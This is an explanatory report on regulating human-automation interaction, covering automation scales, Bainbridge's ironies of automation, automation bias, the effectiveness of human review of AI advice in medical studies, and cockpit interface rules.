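# Regulating how people and AI systems work together: lessons from aviation and other safety-critical fields

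## How people and machines share control, and where a regulator can act

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people and automated systems carry out a task together, and how the division of work between them affects safety. The field developed around aircraft cockpits, power stations and chemical plants, and now also covers cars that steer themselves on motorways, software that reads medical scans, and AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Regulators take an interest because a person and an automated system can together cause an accident even when the system meets its specification and the person follows their training.

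Suppose a cooling line in a chemical plant slowly clogs. The automatic controller works as designed, keeping the temperature on target by opening a valve a little further each hour. The operator watches the temperature, as trained, and sees a flat line. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature climbs, and the operator first learns of a fault that began hours earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it can no longer be controlled. In this example, the valve's position was the only early sign of trouble, but the screen did not show it, so the operator had no chance to act on it.

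Help from a machine can also make performance worse simply by adding work. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer aid than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### Operators, overseers and the loop

The control-room screen is part of the human-machine interface, meaning everything a person and an automated system use to exchange information and commands, including displays, alerts, controls, text and requests for approval. An operator, such as a pilot, driver, clinician or case worker, works with the system while it runs. An overseer has the job of watching an automated system and correcting or stopping it. One person often holds both roles, as a pilot does when flying on autopilot. But a hospital might give a safety officer the power to switch off a diagnostic program that the officer never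 uses, which would make the officer only an overseer.

In shared control, a person and an automated system both contribute to one task. They may work at the same time, as when a driver steers with the car's help, or in turns, as when the autopilot flies the cruise and the pilot lands.

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's role in shared control as in, on or out of the loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must act or approve before the system's output takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts with nobody in a position to stop it.

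Researchers also use "out of the loop" in a psychological sense, for an operator who sits at the controls but has lost track of what the process is doing. The plant operator above was meant to be on the loop but was out of it in this sense. That gap is why the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned a conference of aviation authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The role also has to be workable, with training, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover.

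### Three scales of automation

Terms such as "human in the loop" are too coarse for a regulator to decide which rules apply to which product. Researchers and agencies have therefore built finer scales, and the three most widely used each measure something different.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. It rates how much of each stage the machine performs, from low to high, so a task gets four ratings rather than one. The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate, and how far.

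The rating has ten levels for decisions and actions. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 the computer acts only once the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 8 it reports only on request, at level 9 it reports only if its program calls for it, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The human is in the loop at levels 2 to 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 onwards, a person can at best undo what the computer has already done.

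Carmakers and road regulators use a scale to classify driving automation by who does the driving and who must step in when something goes wrong. The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, even if the car sounds warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 feature continuously controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature, called partial driving automation, controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, while a "fallback-ready user" stays prepared to resume control on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that user under its specified conditions, and a Level 5 system isn't limited to such conditions.

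EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* points out that a level applies to a feature in a particular setting, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in a car park. SAE International leaves warning systems off the scale because they do not change the driver's role. That is true of the formal role, but the levels do not measure whether warnings change how much attention drivers pay.

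A good deal of law depends on the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, treats Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving systems" and Level 2 as assistance to a driver. Bracketed text in a House of Representatives discussion draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) would go further and make an automated driving system the driver of the vehicle whenever the system is engaged.

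In a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranks AI systems by how much authority passes from the person to the machine. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| EASA level | What the system does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the person take in and analyse information | Full |
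| 1B | Helps the person choose, for example by suggesting a radio frequency | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction, as in an automatic landing that the pilot can break off | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, like a virtual co-pilot that shares out tasks with the pilot | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone unless an alert brings the person in, as with one supervisor for a fleet of drones | Limited |
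| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None |

A system that fits several levels is classified at the highest, and an applicant who is unsure must assume the higher level. The 2024 paper gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. A draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person is remote or absent. EASA's current scheme also has a Level 0, for AI that processes information in the background and has no contact with a user and no link to a decision.

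### What a single number hides

A hypothetical program reads chest X-rays. It moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list, outlines any shadow on the lung, estimates the probability of cancer, and recommends for or against a follow-up. The radiologist decides, writes the report and books the appointment. On the four-stage scale, the program rates high for acquiring and analysing information, about 4 out of 10 for deciding, because it puts forward one option, and 1 for acting. EASA wrote its levels for aviation, but under them the program would be level 1B, because it supports a decision that a person makes.

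The label 1B is correct but omits much of what a hospital would need to know. On EASA's scale, sorting incoming information counts as 1A, the lowest level of assistance, where the person keeps full authority. But if the radiologist gets through only the first sixty scans in a day, the program's sorting determines which patients wait until the next day, and no one reviews that choice. The four-stage profile at least shows a high rating at the stage where the sorting happens.

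Suppose the hospital changes one setting so that the program files the clearest scans as normal without a radiologist seeing them. Nothing changes for the other patients, but the whole system moves from 1B to 3B because the label is based on the highest level reached.

Neither scale records whether the radiologist sees the program's result before or after looking at the scan, or how many minutes each scan gets. These details can affect automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita examine this bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) through incidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air defence units.

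EASA does not claim that its label captures all this. The level stays fixed even if the division of work shifts during a flight, and it helps determine how much evidence an applicant must supply. Even for that purpose, the boundaries between levels are not always clear. In the concept paper's overview, the person carries out every action at Level 1, but the paper's detailed guidance allows some automatic action at that level without changing the classification.

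Levels of automation have a mixed record of predicting how well a person and a machine will perform together. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* compared different divisions of labour in a dynamic control task. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When it failed, people recovered less well if they had been cut out of that stage. This supports the idea that the effects of automation depend on which stage of a task is automated, as well as how much. But in a reply to Kaber, another researcher in the field, Jamieson and Skraaning share much of Kaber's doubt about the evidence, including the worry that such models may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. Levels are useful for deciding which rules apply to a product, but they are weak evidence that the product is safe.

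### Bainbridge's ironies

The trouble with recovery is what one would expect from Bainbridge's 1983 argument. In it, a designer regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates whatever can be automated. The designer's own errors then become a major source of operating problems. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and may have no planned support for doing them. These tasks are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

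Automation makes it harder for an operator to take over. Physical skills fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly in a few moves, while one who is out of practice makes it swing around the target and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or the correction is causing the swings. Operators also learn how the plant behaves, and keep track of its current state, by controlling it. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency leaves no time for this. It also tends to require unusual actions, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than average.

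Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, going back to Mackworth in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can signal a problem, but then someone must notice when the alarm itself is faulty. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

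When a machine makes the decisions, a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may not have a sound basis even for that.

Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in active control could do. The remaining job is both boring and responsible, and people resist it. At one automated plant, night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Bainbridge also says that the most successful systems, where people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

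All this comes from a short paper that reasons from studies of plant operators and pilots. It gives no accident rates and does not show that automation makes things worse overall. Bainbridge reports an experiment by Ephrath and Young in which manual control did better on a single simple task but the autopilot did better in a busy cockpit simulator. Hayes and Skogstad (2025) observe in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* that airliners have become heavily automated and that commercial flight has a safety record that has largely won the public's trust.

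The argument is strongest where failures are rare, the operator has little time, and the process cannot simply stop. Bainbridge holds that a plant that can shut down at low cost should do so automatically. If a failure develops within seconds and would have unacceptable consequences, nobody should build the plant unless its automation can handle that failure reliably.

A later paper, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), extends the point from automation to safety engineering as a whole. It argues that training, procedures and design tend to treat human variability as a liability, even though few of these measures would work without people who adapt. Bainbridge had already noticed an example in training, where companies teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

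### Where a regulator can act

A regulator can act on the machine and its interface, on the person, or on the organisation that brings the two together and sets staffing, workload and hours. It has six tools for doing so.

Design rules and approval before sale apply mainly to the machine before anyone uses it. Design rules state what a product and its interface must do. For instance, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act. Approval before sale requires the manufacturer to prove to an authority that the product meets such rules. An aviation expert whom Hayes and Skogstad interviewed described manufacturers that spend five years testing a component and then avoid changing it. This approach is poorly suited to software that is updated often.

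Licensing applies to the person and reserves the operator's job for people who have shown they are competent. EASA's plan for its AI rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the licensing rules for aircrew and air traffic controllers among the rules affected.

The remaining tools apply once the system is running, and they can reach the manufacturer and the organisation as well as the operator. Under monitoring in use, companies must report what happens in service. NHTSA has required reports of certain crashes involving Level 2 features and automated driving systems since 2021, and in May 2026 it sought approval for three more years in a notice titled *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Accident investigators work out how a failure happened so that others can prevent the next one, but an expert in Hayes and Skogstad's study thought it almost impossible to trace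 events in this way through an AI system. Liability determines who must answer for harm, which gives that party a reason to prevent it. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, but some of the study's experts would move part of that responsibility to the designer as AI does more of the flying.

Most of these tools examine either the machine or the operator, not how the two work together. In the plant with the clogged cooling line, the controller could have passed its approval and the operator could have held a valid licence. One of the questions EASA suggests authorities ask applicants is whether the role expected of the human is realistic, in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. Answering it requires evidence of how operators behave with the finished system, including when it fails, which a specification and a licence do not provide.

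## Why people rely too much on automation, or too little

Operators sometimes follow automated advice when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give an example of the first mistake from the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures despite plenty of evidence against them, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. The same report describes a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system in which a bias against automation caused harm.

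A regulator has to consider both too much and too little reliance on automation, because a measure that reduces one can increase the other. For example, a warning that makes radiologists doubt a program's bad advice may also make them doubt its good advice.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that a person takes the machine's answer as a shortcut instead of looking at the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes this standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues.

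This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the hypothetical chest X-ray program outlines nothing and the radiologist passes a scan with a visible tumour. In an error of commission, the person follows a machine's wrong advice, as when the program marks a harmless old scar as suspicious and the radiologist orders a biopsy, although last year's scan shows the same scar. Commission errors also happen with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs.

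Complacency concerns how closely a person monitors the machine. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions have three parts: an operator is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. A radiologist who studies every scan but defers to the program's opinion shows automation bias without complacency, while one who stops opening the scans at the bottom of the program's list is complacent. The third part is awkward for a regulator because it identifies complacency only after something has gone wrong. It is more useful to look for the reduced checking itself, which an inspector can observe before then.

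Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or opinion to influence later judgement, whoever supplies it. A colleague's guess can anchor a radiologist just as a program's can. Automation bias applies only to advice from machines, so an experimenter can separate the two by presenting the same advice as a person's and seeing whether people follow it less.

It can also be reasonable to trust a machine. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term "cognitive deference" for cases in which clinicians give an AI's recommendation more weight than their own assessment. Whether they should depends on the quality of the recommendation and on their grounds for accepting it. A radiologist who knows that the program is better than she is at finding small tumours has good grounds for following it, even when it turns out to be wrong. Proving automation bias therefore requires a pattern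 over many cases rather than a single bad outcome.

Two rates describe that pattern. The first is how often people switch to the machine's answer when they were wrong at first and it was right. The second is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the machine was wrong. Calibrated reliance would bring both close to 100%. Someone who always follows the machine's advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions with an AI's help. They scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent but often made mistakes in both directions.

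Disuse means failing to use automation that would have helped. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* contrasts it with misuse, which includes both automation bias and complacency. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises a likely case of disuse, an early trial of GPT-4 in which physicians with access to the model reasoned no better than physicians with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the usual explanation is that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

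### Why attention drifts away from a reliable machine

Attention is limited, so an operator who gives more of it to one source has less for the others. Rechecking a source that is almost always right rarely turns up an error, so people check it less over time. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that researchers often understand automation bias, the one cognitive bias that the EU's AI law names, as a lack or misplacement of attention. On this view, the bias is a side effect of checking reliable sources less, a habit that serves people well most of the time.

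Overreliance grows as automation becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of any error.

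A radiologist who reads sixty scans a day with a program that errs in 1% of cases will encounter an error roughly every other day. At an error rate of 0.1%, that becomes one error about every seventeen working days, among a thousand correct results. The radiologist may also never hear about the errors they miss, so those would look like successes for the program.

Working conditions also affect how much people rely on automation. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that users defer more to outputs that are harder to verify independently. Many of these conditions also apply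 to drivers of partly automated cars and to people who approve an AI agent's requests all day.

Experience reduces deference to wrong advice but doesn't eliminate it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Strong deference evidently doesn't take months of habit to develop, since the readers had seen only ten suggestions before the errors began. But the AI was simulated and made far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't apply directly to practice.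 Older research on mammograms, cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), found that experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

### When a human check reduces errors

A reviewer can correct an AI's wrong answers but can also override its right ones. Whether review helps depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects (the catch rate), and *f* the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

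Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, two groups of errors remain: the AI errors that the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *c*), and the right answers that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*. The total is smaller than *e* only if

*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

The left side is the share of all cases that the reviewer fixes, and the right side is the share that the reviewer breaks. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 cases with two made-up programs. The catch rate is lower for the better program because rare errors are harder to spot.

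| | Program wrong in 5% of cases | Program wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 4 |
| Wrongful override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | about 26 |

The same reviewer improves the weaker program's results but makes the stronger program's worse. Even a reviewer who caught all ten of the stronger program's errors would still change about twenty right answers to wrong ones, doubling the number of errors. At that level of accuracy, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer overrides fewer right answers.

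These numbers are illustrative. The calculation assumes that each case has one right answer and that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with that answer. It uses average rates, although a reviewer may be much better on some kinds of case than on others. It also leaves out the reviewer's time.

Most importantly, it counts all errors as equally bad. Suppose the four errors caught in the second case were missed cancers, and the twenty spoiled answers were healthy patients sent for another scan. A hospital that thinks a missed cancer is more than five times as bad as an unnecessary scan should keep the reviewer. A regulator may also want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as explaining decisions to patients.

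A person catches more of a machine's errors when the two tend to fail on different cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that using a language model as a second reader in medicine improves safety only if the model does not fail on the same cases as the first reader for the same reasons. For example, a radiologist's review won't catch a program's error if the same faint shadow misled both.

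The study by Chanda and colleagues has enough data to put numbers into the inequality. Their AI, CORA, searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and gave an answer with citations. Each physician answered 16 questions alone and could revise each answer after seeing CORA's. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

But the published counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answers corrected 31 of its 92 errors, a catch rate of 34%. They were wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, an override rate of 10%. So the physicians made 128 errors with CORA's help, and CORA alone would have made 92. The questions were multiple-choice, with no patient to examine, and the physicians' task was to answer them, not to audit CORA. Still, the override rate was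 about five times the one in the made-up example.

### Physicians and a failing heart-sound program

People often defend human oversight as a safeguard in case an AI that works well on average breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026).

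Forty-eight physicians each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set its advice by hand to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong. Half the physicians saw the AI's advice first. The other half had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer, a technique called cognitive forcing.

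The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. After the experiment, only six of them (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

In the first block, one suggestion in ten was wrong, so the physicians would have scored 90% by accepting every suggestion. They scored 81%, which means that they rejected at least 9% of the AI's correct advice, even if they accepted every wrong suggestion. In the later blocks they scored higher than the AI, so they caught some of its errors, but they scored lower than physicians working unaided. In the last block every suggestion was wrong, so a physician who realised this could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite.

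Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help overall. In the last block, physicians who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The unaided answers of the answer-first group had not become less accurate over the session, so these physicians were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

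The study has limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The task was a single judgement in a laboratory, without a patient's history or vital signs. Every participant saw the AI get worse in the same order within one session, so fatigue or practice could have affected the later blocks. The last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so the design cannot separate their effects. A real malfunction would probably be subtler, and so might be harder to notice, and physicians in a hospital would be busier.

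Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone. The second is that they should do no worse than the person alone. The physicians failed the first standard when the AI worked well and the second when it worked badly. If a rule requires "effective" oversight without specifying a standard, a hospital can choose whichever one it can meet.

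### Results across many experiments

The heart-sound results fit a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

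Combining people and AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Both results appeared in one set of experiments that used the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. Human review therefore works best where the AI is weakest relative to people, which is also where an organisation has least reason to install the AI.

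The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose between fixed options. Results were significantly better when people created something, such as a text or an image.

Most of this research was on older systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at generative AI in 420 papers, nearly all of them new, they found much the same as before. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

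The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small human audits. The results varied so widely between experiments that an average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or office. But two analyses of almost entirely different studies both found that a person and an AI together usually do better than the person alone, and usually do worse than the better of the two working alone.

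In most of these experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person made the final choice, as in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation and the experiments differed in other ways. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal that goes further, in which developers would test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians and experts would then audit random samples of its work.

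Wrong advice from a language model can worsen physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even when they have been trained to evaluate such advice critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included this training. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases and were free to ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3%, while the others scored 84.9%.

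There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who had not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which is good evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. But the comparison doesn't measure what doctors do on the rare occasions when the chatbot is wrong.

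### Explanations

If a program shows its reasons, a person can in principle check them and reject a bad answer. But reasons also make an answer more persuasive, even when it is wrong.

Explanations from AI improved people's accuracy in several studies. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, although 20 of them did worse. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

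The third format was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. It brought no clear gain over working without AI, even though doctors are taught to think this way to avoid settling on one answer too early. When the first suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is a little uncertain, because GPT-4 also gave more correct diagnoses in that format. The advantage remained after a statistical correction for GPT-4's accuracy, but it was not significant in cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

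The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the main figures. Explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the advice was bad, while medical students deferred more to the AI. An expert can check an explanation against what they already know, but it may be the main evidence a beginner has.

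Citations are a form of explanation that readers can check, at least in theory. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had a correct answer sometimes saw a wrong one from CORA. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of CORA's sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases when at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the cases are grouped by the physicians' own ratings of the sources, so a plausible wrong answer may have made its sources look better. Still, the results suggest that citations protect readers from a wrong answer only when readers can see that the sources don't support it.

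*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, offers one reason for the conflicting results. It found that explanations were associated with better combined performance when people also learned whether each decision had been right, and with worse performance when they didn't. Feedback may teach people which explanations to believe. Many professionals get little of it; a radiologist, for example, may never learn what happened to a patient. A regulator that requires explanations might therefore do more good by also requiring that decision-makers be told the outcomes.

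### Confidence displays and warnings

A confidence display shows reviewers which cases need a second look. It should help them catch more of the AI's errors when its confidence is low and override fewer correct answers when it is high. This works only if most of the AI's errors are in the low-confidence cases. If the display shows high confidence in a wrong answer, reviewers are less likely to check it.

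Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites more recent studies in which information about a model's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice and reduced overreliance.

The strongest evidence for physicians comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red signal rating its advice on each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Three other language models produced the signal, so it didn't depend on ChatGPT judging itself. We can't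 tell from the trial whether the benchmark figure or the signal helped, because the physicians saw both together. Physicians would also normally see errors in far fewer than half of their cases, and a signal that rarely turns red may lose some of its effect.

The benchmark figure is the more doubtful of the two. Physicians in the heart-sound study also received an accuracy figure at the start, and it was badly out of date by the end. A signal that changes from case to case might at least reflect a fault.

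General warnings are less effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with a language model's advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model badly. A disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help people identify the wrong ones, so the simplest way to heed it is to trust every answer a little less. People then reject more of the bad advice, but also more of the good advice.

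### Answering before seeing the advice

The case for having people answer first is that they will already have examined the evidence and can compare the machine's answer with their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that techniques like this, known as cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance on AI. Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where its record was already mixed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which it failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

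The dermatology experiments support having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. According to Columbia DBMI, both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The heart-sound study suggests the opposite, though its groups of 24 were small enough that the poor result in the last block could partly be chance. But in the study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered first, and they still changed 15 of 23 correct answers to a wrong one that came with a supportive-looking citation. On this evidence, answering first probably makes people less likely to adopt the AI's view without thinking, but it does little for someone who has thought about the case, is unsure, and then sees a confident recommendation from the AI.

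Having people record their own answer before they see the AI's advice is also useful when it doesn't change anyone's mind. Once the correct answers are known, an organisation can compare the first answers, the AI's advice and the final answers to calculate how often its reviewers correct the AI when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. However, people must do the whole task before getting any help, and the time this takes may remove the reason for buying the AI.

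An organisation can also test its reviewers directly. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a blog post about the heart-sound study, suggests planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. With 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. The test should also count how often reviewers overturn correct results, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. Measuring an override rate near 2% to within one percentage point takes about a thousand correct cases. Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone must remove them before they affect a patient or customer. Planting them also makes errors more common, which should help keep reviewers alert but may make the measured catch rate higher than the rate in ordinary work.

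Individual reviewers are poorly placed to notice a slow decline in the system's performance. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers watch for it with tools that track results across many patients, since thousands of cases may reveal a change in the share of abnormal findings that ten would not.

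## What the interface must tell the operator: the cockpit rules

Aviation regulators set rules for the interface itself because a pilot whose automation fails in flight has only the cockpit's displays, sounds and controls to go by, and perhaps less than a minute to work out what has happened. A hospital, by contrast, can review thousands of cases to find out whether a program has got worse. Air France 447 and Asiana 214 are good tests of the cockpit rules because in both accidents the pilots started with an aircraft they could have flown safely by hand.

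### Awareness, modes and authority

In the psychologist Mica Endsley's widely used definition, situation awareness is perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot coming in to land might perceive that the speed is 130 knots and falling, understand that the engines are idling, and project that the aircraft will soon be too slow to climb away. A perfectly accurate speed display helps the pilot perceive the speed, but may do little to help with understanding or projection.

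Pilots must keep track of the automation's modes, the settings that determine what a system does with a given command. An airliner's autopilot and autothrottle have many of them. Mode confusion is the operator's mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or which functions are active. Unlike automation bias and complacency, it need not involve too much trust in the machine. A pilot may trust a working autothrottle exactly as much as it deserves, yet think it is holding the speed when it is dormant. Advice to trust machines less would not correct that mistake.

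Authority in a cockpit determines whether the pilot's or the automation's command prevails when the two conflict. It is separate from responsibility. Aircraft makers generally agree that the crew is responsible for the safety of the flight, but they disagree about how far the automation may restrict the crew's actions.

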